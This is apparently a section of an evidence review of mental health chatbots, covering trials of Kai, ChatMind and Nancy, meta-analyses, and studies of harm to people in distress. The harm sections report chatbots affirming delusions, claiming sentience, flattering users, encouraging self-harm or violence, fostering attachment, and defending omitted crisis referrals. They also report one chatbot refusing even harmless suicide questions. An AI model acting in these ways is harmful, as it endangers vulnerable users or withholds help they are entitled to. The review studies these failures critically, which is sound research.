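The largest recent trial tested Kai, a WhatsApp and iMessage chatbot that combines open conversation with exercises from CBT and other therapies, daily check-ins and a memory of earlier chats. In Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues' *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), 995 distressed Israeli students received 12 weeks of Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy or a place on a waiting list. Anat Shoshani, who led the trial, is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai (Dolan, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, 2026).

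Anxiety ended up about 2.2 points lower with Kai than with either alternative, although it had fallen by only about 1 point among the students who used Kai. The explanation is in a second paper, apparently on the same trial, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*. It gives the average GAD-7 scores of 977 students:

| Group | Before | After 12 weeks | Change | Kai's advantage |
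|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 | |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 | 2.09 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 | 2.07 |

Kai's users improved by 0.91 points while the students on the waiting list got worse by 1.16, so more than half of the 2.07-point difference comes from the waiting-list students getting worse. (The published differences, 2.10 and 2.08, are adjusted for age and gender.)

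The fall of 0.91 is less than a quarter of the 4-point threshold, so the average user probably didn't feel noticeably calmer than at the start. The gap of about 2 points, half the threshold, is the better estimate of Kai's effect, because random assignment makes it likely that Kai's users would otherwise have got worse too. On this reading, Kai mostly protected students from becoming more anxious. Shoshani told Dolan that the trial took place during a prolonged period of national stress, which may be why the others got worse. In calmer times, people on waiting lists often improve, as they did in the Therabot trial, so there might be less worsening for Kai to prevent.

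Kai's advantage looks far larger when measured by how many students dropped below a cut-off score. Among students who started at 10 or above on the GAD-7, 56.5% of those using Kai finished below 10, compared with 10.4% in group therapy and 7.3% on the waiting list. However, this measure counts a drop from 10 to 9 the same as a drop from 18 to 5, and people can also cross a cut-off without any treatment. On the trial's post-traumatic stress questionnaire, 54% of the waiting-list students who were above the cut-off later dropped below it, and Kai had no significant effect on those symptoms overall.

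Kai's advantage over group therapy doesn't show that it can match a good therapist. Group therapy reduced anxiety no more than waiting did, which suggests that this version was a weak treatment for anxiety. Students in both groups spent roughly 16 hours in total, but each 90-minute group session had about 20 students, leaving each of them less than five minutes to speak. Kai's users spent an average of 82 minutes a week on their own concerns, whenever they liked. Group therapy did reduce depression more than waiting did, and Kai's lead over it on depression was only 0.65 points, which was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

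The trial's strengths include a large sample and analysts who didn't know which group was which. Shoshani and colleagues call it preregistered, but its registration is dated 12 May 2025, a month after data collection began. Only 64% of the students responded three months after treatment. Among them, Kai's advantage on anxiety was 1.6 points over group therapy and 2.0 over the waiting list. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events, but the trial excluded anyone with psychosis or acute suicidal thoughts, so it can't show how Kai handles the people most at risk.

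Dolan reports that students who used Kai also became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. That would be good if they no longer needed therapy, but worrying if they needed more help than Kai could give.

### Purpose-built chatbots against ChatGPT

A company that builds a mental health chatbot usually wants to know whether it helps more than ChatGPT, which many people already use. Two trials in 2026 made this comparison and got different results.

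*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatMind, an app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards a goal. The study recruited 185 adults and analysed data from 147 of them. For three weeks, 44 had ChatMind sessions, 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires. The ChatGPT group used GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, both now old.

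Both chatbots reduced depression on the PHQ-9 compared with questionnaires alone, by 0.47 standard deviations for ChatMind and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither significantly affected anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. The two chatbots differed by only 0.19 points on the PHQ-9.

This doesn't show that the chatbots are equally good. With groups of 44 and 60, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or more, which is roughly 2.5 PHQ-9 points. Kuta and colleagues planned the study as a pilot and did not aim to detect small effects. Participants also didn't need to have symptoms to join, so some had little room to improve.

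The structured app, ChatMind, also lost more people, with only 39% of its users completing all nine sessions, compared with 62% for ChatGPT. This is a disadvantage even if ChatMind's sessions are better for those who stay, because a treatment can't help someone who stops using it. Kuta and colleagues recruited partly through another app owned by ChatMind's parent company, whose users may be keener on such products than most people.

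The second trial was larger and favoured the purpose-built chatbot. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of a Psychological Counseling Domain-Specific Chatbot (Nancy)*, randomly assigned 501 Mandarin-speaking adults with at least mild symptoms to Nancy, ChatGPT, an e-book or a waiting list for 28 days. Nancy runs on a language model specialised for counselling. These were its advantages at the end:

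| Compared with | Depression (PHQ-9 points) | Anxiety (GAD-7 points) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 2.13 | 1.58 |
| Waiting list | 2.95 | 1.90 |
| E-book | 5.81 | 3.35 |

All six differences were statistically significant. ChatGPT appears to have reduced depression by only about 0.8 points compared with waiting (the second row minus the first). Nancy's advantage over ChatGPT would be worth having across many users, but it is less than half the change one person would notice.

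If Nancy beat the waiting list by 2.95 points and the e-book by 5.81, people given the e-book ended up almost 3 points more depressed than people given nothing. A self-help book is unlikely to cause that. Perhaps people were disappointed to get a book instead of a chatbot, or different kinds of people dropped out of each group. Something other than the treatment may have changed one group's scores by more than Nancy's lead over ChatGPT, so it would be sensible to wait for another trial before relying on that lead.

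The two trials don't really conflict, because Nancy's advantage over ChatGPT was 0.44 standard deviations, a difference Kuta and colleagues could easily have missed. Together they suggest that a purpose-built chatbot may help somewhat more than ChatGPT, but that being purpose-built doesn't guarantee this. A health service might still prefer a purpose-built chatbot for its crisis procedures, which these comparisons of average scores hardly test.

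### What the pooled results cover

A meta-analysis combines the results of many trials, which makes the average more precise but can hide what went into it. Effects here are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean that the chatbot group did better:

- Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, published in November, pooled ten trials with 1,301 people.
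- Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, pooled 29.
- Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, pooled 15 studies and separated scripted chatbots from those using language models.

| Review | Effect on depression | Effect on anxiety |
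|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.03 (not significant) |
| Gong and colleagues | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Du and colleagues, scripted | 0.27 | 0.15 (not significant) |
| Du and colleagues, language models | 0.41 (not significant) | 0.71 (not significant) |

If scores vary as much as they did among the students in the Kai trial, an effect of 0.40 on depression would be about 2 points on the PHQ-9, and Gong and colleagues' figure would be nearly 3. Both are below the 5-point threshold, though such an average could include many people who improved by more.

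These figures are weak evidence about language models. In eight of Yuan and colleagues' ten trials, the chatbot chose from prepared replies. Only two chatbots generated their own, and the paper lists just one of those as using a GPT model. The researchers searched again in August 2026 but added no trials, so the average includes neither Therabot nor Kai. Five trials compared the chatbot with a book or e-book, three with a waiting list, two with usual care and none with a general-purpose chatbot.

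Du and colleagues estimated the effect of language models separately, but the result was too uncertain to use. For depression, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.73 to 1.55, a range that includes both substantial harm and a benefit larger than most therapies achieve. They conclude that robust evidence for these chatbots is lacking. The later Kai and Nancy trials add considerable evidence, but both need repeating by people with no stake in the product.

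The reviews also disagree about anxiety, perhaps partly because of whom the trials recruited. Gong and colleagues criticise an earlier review for including two trials whose participants didn't have symptoms at the start. People without anxiety have little room to improve. Yuan and colleagues included the same two trials, which supplied almost half of the participants in their review, but they describe these people as having symptoms or a diagnosis. Gong and colleagues also calculated effects from changes since the start, whereas Yuan and colleagues used final scores.

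Even the more favourable average is a poor guide to a new product. Gong and colleagues estimate that the true effect in another similar trial could range from a large reduction in depression (1.23) to a slight increase (−0.13). They rate the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. The effect on depression also fell to 0.32 at follow-up, and the effect on anxiety was no longer significant. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* that mixing unlike comparison groups adds to the problem.

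### Judging the session instead of the symptoms

When a trial follows people for weeks, the model may be out of date before the trial ends. Having experts judge single sessions is quicker. Limbic, a mental health software company, did this in Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues' *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*.

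Each of 227 people had one text conversation with a language model alone, the same model guided by Limbic's clinical reasoning software, or a licensed cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) therapist. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymous transcripts on a standard scale of therapists' competence in CBT.

Models with the added clinical reasoning scored 43% higher on average than the plain models, and also higher than the human therapists. The improvement was similar for all four models. Because the plain and guided versions used the same underlying model, comparing them gives the clearest evidence here that adding clinical reasoning improves a session. None of the trials that measured symptoms came as close to isolating which component of a chatbot helps.

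The comparison with therapists is weaker. Only six therapists took part, according to Emora Health's *AI outperformed therapists*, so the result depends heavily on who they were. They had to type, without seeing or hearing the client, and had no follow-up session. The experts preferred the AI, but clients rated the AI and the therapists about equally. Experts reading a transcript may reward textbook technique that makes little difference to the client.

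A session can go well without the person recovering. Rollwage and colleagues looked for a link between the two in records of 8,920 people who used Limbic's app. Of those whose conversations used the reasoning software most, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those whose conversations used it less. But the software is most active during structured therapy sessions, and nobody assigned people to have more of these. People with the energy and motivation to complete structured sessions may have been more likely to recover anyway.

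### What the therapeutic alliance can show

Clients who have a good relationship with their human therapist tend to do better. Researchers call this relationship the therapeutic alliance, meaning the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals. They measure it with questionnaires and now give similar ones to chatbot users.

Chatbots get surprisingly high ratings for alliance. The review *Artificial intelligence in mental health care* cites averages of 3.36 out of 5 overall and 3.80 for the bond, close to those for CBT with a person. Therabot's users also reported an alliance similar to that with a human therapist, but the trial had no human therapists, so that comparison must rely on ratings from outside it. The questions may also mean different things to the two groups. A patient who agrees that "my therapist cares about me" may mean that the therapist would notice if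 she stopped coming, while a chatbot user may only mean that the replies sound kind.

The Kai trial's measure was closer to one of style. Its questionnaire had 15 items on warmth, empathy and professionalism, according to ReachMD. Students who gave Kai higher ratings used it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.31), and those who used it more improved more (0.58). Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.18, so a student whose rating was one standard deviation above average would be expected to improve by 0.18 standard deviations more through using Kai more.

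The trial randomly assigned students to Kai, but it did not randomise the strength of their alliance with it. Students who were already improving may have liked Kai more and so kept writing. More motivated students may also have given higher ratings, used Kai more and been more likely to recover. The same problem affects the finding that lonelier students used Kai about twice as much and improved more. Shoshani and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory and call for caution, even though greater use accounts for the whole association in their statistical model.

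People can also form a strong alliance with a chatbot that isn't a treatment. Bernaerts and colleagues found that Belgians who reported a stronger alliance with their chatbot also used it somewhat more often, and most of them were using ChatGPT. A company could raise its alliance scores by making a chatbot more agreeable, without helping anyone recover. Alliance is worth measuring to learn whether users feel understood, but it can't replace measuring symptoms.

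### Whether empathy or personalisation does the work

None of these trials varied empathy or personalisation while keeping everything else the same. Therabot, Kai and Nancy each combined sympathetic replies, therapy techniques, adaptation to the user and constant availability. When people using such a chatbot improve more than people on a waiting list, any of these features could be responsible, as could writing about one's problems several times a week.

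Two results suggest that sounding empathetic doesn't fully explain the benefits. People found Nancy and ChatGPT about equally empathetic (35.5 and 34.9 on the trial's scale), but Nancy reduced depression and anxiety more. According to Dolan, students rated Kai about as warm as the psychologists who led the groups, but Kai did better on anxiety. Both differences probably came from something other than perceived warmth, such as the exercises, the timing or the time spent on each person's problems.

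A chatbot may still need some empathy to keep people writing, but beyond that point more may add little. Nobody has tested this by giving some users a cold version, and the earlier studies in which people rated single replies can't show whether it's true, because they didn't track anyone's symptoms.

The evidence on personalisation is just as indirect. Kai chose exercises based on an initial assessment and adapted them as it gathered more information, while the therapy groups followed a shared programme. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that this difference may explain part of Kai's advantage, but its round-the-clock access may too. In Limbic's comparison, the reasoning software improved the ratings for empathy, structure and CBT technique together, so we can't tell which of these mattered most to the clients.

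A better trial would change one ingredient at a time. *Anna vs. Judith* (2026) does this with the type of therapy, by comparing two AI-delivered treatments for social anxiety, one cognitive behavioural and the other psychodynamic, which explores how past relationships and inner conflicts shape present feelings. A builder could use the same approach for empathy and personalisation, with four versions of one chatbot:

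| | Exercises chosen for this user | Exercises chosen for a different user |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges feelings | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Polite but neutral | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Everyone would get the same model, library of exercises and crisis procedures. In versions 2 and 4, the exercises would come from the plan of another user with similar scores, making them equally varied but not personal. Comparing the rows would show the effect of empathy, and comparing the columns the effect of personalisation. If empathy and personalisation helped only in combination, version 1 would have better results than the other three, though detecting this would take more participants.

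To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference on the PHQ-9, the trial would need about 800 people, with 400 in each row and each column, plus enough to replace dropouts. Detecting a 2-point difference would take about 200. The researchers should register the trial before anyone joins, have someone outside the company analyse the results, and report how many people in each version improved or got worse by at least 5 points. They should also follow everyone for several months, including those who stop using the chatbot, and ask whether they found other help.

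## Finding and measuring harm to people in distress

A chatbot can lower the average depression score in a trial and still seriously harm a few people. Trials may also leave out the people most at risk, as the trial of Kai did. Researchers have therefore studied how chatbots affect such people through invented conversations, surveys, psychiatrists' notes and the chat logs of users who say a chatbot harmed them.

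Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, sorted 119 papers on the subject into five groups. (Diel also led the survey of German outpatients described earlier.) The groups rest on very different evidence:

| Subject | Papers | Main evidence | What researchers still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks in general | 32 | Argument | How often any of the harms happens |
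| Poor replies to people seeking mental health support | 29 | 18 tests with invented messages, some interviews, one survey, one case report | That the poor replies harm people |
| Weaker thinking after relying on a chatbot | 15 | Correlations, interviews, three experiments | That the effect lasts |
| Emotional dependence | 36 | 19 correlational studies, interviews, forum posts, one experiment | That chatbots cause it |
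| Delusions | 7 | Six papers of argument, one test with invented messages | That replies make real patients' delusions worse |

The 32 argument-based papers name 22 kinds of harm, from false information to the sudden shutdown of a service that people depend on. Thirteen mention risks to private data, the most of any harm, but this count only shows what worries researchers. The strongest experimental evidence is that people who hand a mental task to a chatbot do worse on later tasks, a harm that has little to do with distress. Diel and colleagues didn't grade the quality of the papers, and they left out research on benefits, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

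### Recognising a crisis without acting on it

Suppose the student whose flatmate stopped paying rent writes, "There's no point, nobody can do anything," and the chatbot replies, "That sounds so heavy. I'm glad you told me." The reply is kind and acknowledges her hopelessness, but it doesn't ask whether she is thinking of suicide or tell her whom she could call.

Early tests found cruder failures. In 2025 a team led by Jared Moore of Stanford University tested chatbots that claimed to offer therapy. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the chatbots often responded dangerously to simulated users with clear signs of crisis. In the best-known example, a user said he had just lost his job and asked about tall bridges in New York. The chatbot said it was sorry about the job but missed the danger and described a bridge.

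*Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul et al., 2026) reviews 11 studies with similar results. In one, none of 29 commercial mental health chatbots responded adequately to a suicidal crisis. In another, researchers asked three general-purpose chatbots 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. The chatbots refused the most dangerous questions, and two of them always answered the safest ones, but the chatbots didn't meaningfully distinguish between intermediate levels of risk.

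A builder could make a chatbot refuse more questions about suicide, but people with harmless questions might then not get a straight answer either. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) put those 30 questions to newer models and to Ash, a purpose-built mental health chatbot made by the company where several of them work. GPT-5.2 answered high-risk questions directly 56% of the time. Ash never did, but it also answered the least risky questions directly only 5% of the time.

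By October 2026 the main complaint had become that chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported this finding in TIME, apparently from *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026). For that study, licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, and listed what a good reply to each should contain. Three language models then judged whether replies from 25 chatbots met those criteria. The judges agreed with the clinicians slightly better than the clinicians agreed with one another.

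| What the reply should do | Criteria met by the median model | Highest score by any model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

(The low score for disclaimers matters less than it seems, because the software that drafted the criteria put one about disclaimers in every conversation.)

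The median model showed compassion far more reliably than it calmed the situation, a pattern Rein and colleagues call "warmth without intervention". A company that tested its chatbot only for harmful content would have missed almost all of this. Models also did little better when the danger was more immediate, meeting about 70% of the criteria when users were planning to harm themselves and 72% when they were already doing so.

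The most quoted result is that models missed at least one step towards suitable help in 35.3% of the conversations where they met every criterion for recognising the crisis. The researchers read 200 of these incomplete replies and found that 94.5% of the conversations offered some route to human help, 77% named a crisis line or an emergency service, and 5.5% offered no route at all. This suggests that about 2% of recognised crises (0.353 × 0.055), rather than a third, ended without any route to help. Most of the other incomplete replies gave partial or generic guidance, and some didn't repeat a referral made earlier in the conversation.

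The claim that models are good at spotting distress also needs qualifying, because by the paper's own counts they met every recognition criterion in only about 68% of the conversations. Some of the failures may be unfair, since the clinicians disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can show recognition in other ways. But other tests suggest that models do have trouble with less obvious signs of risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes 300 role plays designed by clinicians for the company Mpathic, in which six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged over a long conversation. *Between Help and Harm* (2025), which tested three smaller models on more than 2,000 messages, found a similar weakness with indirect signals. Inferring a user's state of mind matters most in these cases,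 because the user hasn't said anything as explicit as "I want to die".

It's unclear why models that recognise a crisis don't do more about it. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that failed a criterion beside a reply that met it, and asked which was the better message to send. The models mostly chose their own. When told the criterion, they usually identified which reply met it, so the cause seems to be a different standard rather than a missing ability. Where a referral was missing, the models defended leaving it out in 39% of their explanations.

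Leaving out the crisis line may sometimes be reasonable, since a user who has already heard about it three times may take a fourth mention as a sign that the conversation is over. Longer replies also scored higher, and the top model's median reply was 747 words, which is a lot to read in a crisis. These tests show that models leave out steps that clinicians asked for, but nobody has shown how often that changes what a person does next.

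### How risk builds up over a conversation

Most of the scripts in *DistressBench* were fixed and lasted three turns at most, so the simulated users couldn't react to what the chatbot wrote. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had a language model play users who could react. Each had one of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or mania, and one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with something risky. The simulated users held 810 conversations of up to ten turns with nine chatbots, and another model rated the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

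Concerning replies were common. They were most serious when the simulated user was prone to psychosis or mania, and least serious for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Psychologically healthy simulated users with the same aims got much safer replies. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Of the nine models tested, all of which are now old, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest, with a score of 1.02, close to the minimum. GPT-5 was next, with 3.02.

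Risk also rose as conversations went on. Some of that rise comes from the test's design, because the researchers told the simulated user to provoke a failure and to stop once one occurred. But they also found evidence that a single reply affects later ones. When they replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a calmer one and continued the conversation, the risk scores of the next five replies were about 0.4 points lower on average. The improvement was small, which suggests that the rest of the conversation still led the chatbot towards concerning replies.

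Weilnhammer and colleagues propose that the worst cases are loops in which ordinary support reinforces the user's particular problem. Taking an anxious belief seriously comforts many people, but it can confirm the fears of someone who sees hidden threats everywhere. On this account, a chatbot that recognises what users want and provides it will do most harm to those whose illness shapes what they want. The study's 27 clinicians agreed only moderately about which replies were concerning (a correlation of 0.41), so there is no exact line between support and reinforcement.

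### Reinforcing delusions

A delusion is a belief that someone keeps despite contrary evidence. Suppose a user writes, "My neighbours are signalling to each other with their porch lights, and I'm terrified." A chatbot could reply, "That sounds frightening. Anyone would be on edge with people watching them." The chatbot acknowledges the fear in its first sentence but accepts in its second that people are watching. A safer reply would be, "That sounds frightening. I don't see a reason to think the lights are about you. Have you been sleeping?"

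Training a model for warmth or giving it a memory profile can make it more likely to accept what a user believes, as the section on accuracy showed. The psychiatric worry is that this happens repeatedly and strengthens the belief. Diel and colleagues describe a proposal by Dohnány and others in which a chatbot adapts to the user's beliefs and repeats them back, and the user takes the agreement as independent support. The strengthened belief then goes back into the chatbot's memory. Diel and colleagues also cite a test by Yeung and others in which chatbots reinforced delusions more readily when users only hinted at them. A system that infers beliefs well might notice such hints sooner, but it could also use them to make its agreement more convincing.

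*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of what these conversations look like. The researchers obtained the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot, many of them through a support group. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 features, had a language model label every message for them, and checked a sample by hand.

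About half of the logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved the idea that the AI was conscious. Chatbots attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or implied that it was sentient. More than 70% of chatbot messages were classed as sycophantic, but this rate is less informative than it looks because it includes summarising what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does and which happened in 36.3% of messages.

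The chatbots responded inconsistently when people described thoughts of suicide or violence. Moore and colleagues manually confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. The chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings after 66% of them, but discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help after only 56%. It encouraged or helped with self-harm after about 10%. It discouraged violence after only 17% of the 82 messages about harming others. The paper gives two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often it encouraged or assisted violence. As in *DistressBench*, the chatbots were better at acknowledging feelings than at taking action in response.

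Warm replies were also associated with longer conversations. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have prolonged them, but this difference doesn't show that it did, because a user who is falling in love would probably keep writing anyway.

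These logs show that chatbots agreed with delusional ideas, often and at length, but they can't show that the agreement caused or worsened the delusions. Everyone in the study had reported harm, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. The study had no comparison group of people with similar beliefs who didn't use a chatbot, or whose chatbot disagreed with them. Some of the 19 may have become ill first and then found that a chatbot would engage with their beliefs. Moore and colleagues also cite Olsen and others' review of psychiatrists' notes, which identified 38 patients whose chatbot use may have been harmful. These cases are a reason to take the problem seriously, but the notes record only what clinicians suspected.

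A study that followed people from before their symptoms began would be more convincing. With users' consent, researchers could search chat logs for the first mention of a belief, then compare what happened after a chatbot agreed with it or questioned it. Users wouldn't be randomly assigned to either response, but researchers could at least establish the order of events.

### Emotional dependence

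Dependence could develop through a different feedback loop. A lonely user tells a chatbot something private. The chatbot infers that she is lonely, replies warmly, and stores what she said. The next evening it asks about what she shared, as a friend would, so she tells it more. Each step looks like good personalised support, but she may eventually confide in nobody else, or find that she can't stop using the chatbot.

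Most studies of chatbot use and loneliness can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people use chatbots. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) covers a paper that links emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment and worse symptoms. According to the headline, chatbots appear to be causing serious psychological harm, but the paper draws on existing research, most of it correlational. However, in one of the few studies to follow people over time, Huang and others questioned 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, while dependence didn't predict later anxiety or depression.

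The largest early experiment was a four-week trial in 2025 by MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, such as personal or impersonal topics. According to Diel and colleagues, the assigned versions made no significant difference, but people who chose to use the chatbot more became more dependent and had worse psychological and social outcomes. This second result is a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, though news coverage often treats it as the trial's main finding. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how they would have felt without one.

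Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested the chatbot's manner more directly in randomised trials with 3,532 people, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They adjusted a model's activations, much as in the steering experiments described earlier, to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less appealing, yet they showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately relationship-seeking versions had the strongest effect. A month of use brought no measurable benefit to people's psychological or social health.

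This is the best evidence that a designer's choices can create attachment, but it covers only one part of the proposed loop, how much the chatbot behaves like a companion. Friendships make it plausible that disclosure deepens attachment, but for chatbots this remains an assumption. A builder could test it by keeping the tone the same and varying whether the chatbot asks about private matters or remembers them the next day. Attachment also doesn't imply dependence, since a person can be fond of a chatbot and still see her friends.

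Researchers don't agree on how to measure dependence either. Many of their questionnaires adapt questions about smartphones or social media, and some mix emotional reliance with practical reliance. Someone who says she would feel lost without ChatGPT may mean she needs it for her job. Diel and colleagues cite a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence, whereas OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures differ mostly because they measure different things.

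When the companion app Soulmate shut down, researchers interviewed 58 of its users, who compared the loss to the death of a loved one. Some tried to recreate their companions on another service.

### Why nobody knows how often harm happens

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Diel and colleagues note that the estimate comes from OpenAI's own classifiers and that nobody outside the company has verified it.

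If OpenAI's figure is roughly right, many people at risk of suicide use ChatGPT, and a general-purpose chatbot needs to handle a crisis well whether or not its maker intended it for mental health. Large numbers are to be expected, since 5.2% of US adults reported serious thoughts of suicide in a survey cited by Elbarbary and colleagues. The survey measured thoughts and OpenAI's figure is based on signs of planning in messages, so comparing them can't show whether ChatGPT's users are at more or less risk than other people.

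The estimate also doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since it would be the same if all of those people had been suicidal before opening the app. A change in the figure would be hard to interpret too. The share could rise because the chatbot became better at helping people in a crisis and attracted more of them, or fall because it answered coldly and drove them away.

Counting deaths has a similar problem. The US suicide rate in 2022 was 14.2 per 100,000 people. Among 100 million users with that rate, about 14,200 would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have written to it shortly beforehand. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 142 deaths a year, and either change would be almost impossible to see in national statistics.

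To measure harm, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use a chatbot, or who use different versions. Companies already give users different versions when they update a model, and they hold the logs. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and public health authorities. Without such data, outsiders can study how chatbots reply to invented users, or the experiences of people who come forward, but they can't calculate the rate of harm from either.

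### Lawsuits and accounts of being helped

Those who have come forward include bereaved families. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot before her death, but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. We can't tell from a single case whether she would have told one of them or nobody if the chatbot hadn't been there.

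Families and former users have taken such cases to court. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025 that alleged dependency, delusions and suicide. Others followed in 2026. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports a mother's allegation that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. A Californian man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. In October 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

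*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight US states also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Many of the states' claims resemble ones that states had settled with Meta in August.

All of these claims against OpenAI are allegations. Diel and colleagues wrote in August that no court had decided the cases they cite. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle suits by several families, including one over the death of a 14-year-old boy who had used a Character.AI companion. A settlement ends a case without a court deciding whether the product caused the death. Even a finding against a company would concern one person and wouldn't show how many others a chatbot had harmed.

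The lawsuits may still be useful to developers, because legal complaints can quote what a chatbot wrote. If a chatbot discouraged someone from confiding in her family, for example, developers can test whether another system does the same, whatever a court decides about the cause of her death.

Other users say that a chatbot helped them in a crisis. Among 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% (about 30 people) reported that it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. Elbarbary and colleagues rate this survey as high concern for bias, and 90% of the students were lonely, so they weren't typical. In the German survey described earlier, most patients who had used a chatbot during a crisis found it unhelpful. Still, if we believe people who say a chatbot harmed them, we shouldn't dismiss people who say one saved them, because both groups are describing what they think would have happened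 otherwise.

Counting lawsuits and survey responses can't show whether chatbots help more people in distress than they harm, because people who were helped have no reason to sue and those who died can't answer a survey. A developer can reasonably conclude that both outcomes probably occur, and that the people who are helped would lose something if a chatbot ended every conversation at the first mention of suicide.

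### Looking for missed cases in a working chatbot

A company can find out how its chatbot replies to users, even though it can't measure everything that happens to them. Stamatis and colleagues did this for Ash, using 20,000 real conversations with users who had agreed to the use of their data. A language model searched the conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinical psychologists read those in which it found signs that Ash's safety classifier had missed. They found three cases of self-harm in which the user received no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk.

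Those three cases are 0.015% of all conversations but 0.38% of the ones the model had flagged. The second figure is more useful, because most conversations contained no risk for Ash to miss. Both rates are far lower than the 8.4% of harmful answers Ash gave to published test prompts about eating disorders. But the researchers ran those tests without Ash's classifier and safety banner, and the test prompts were much more dangerous than ordinary messages. The comparison therefore doesn't show that test prompts exaggerate the risk to someone who is in danger.

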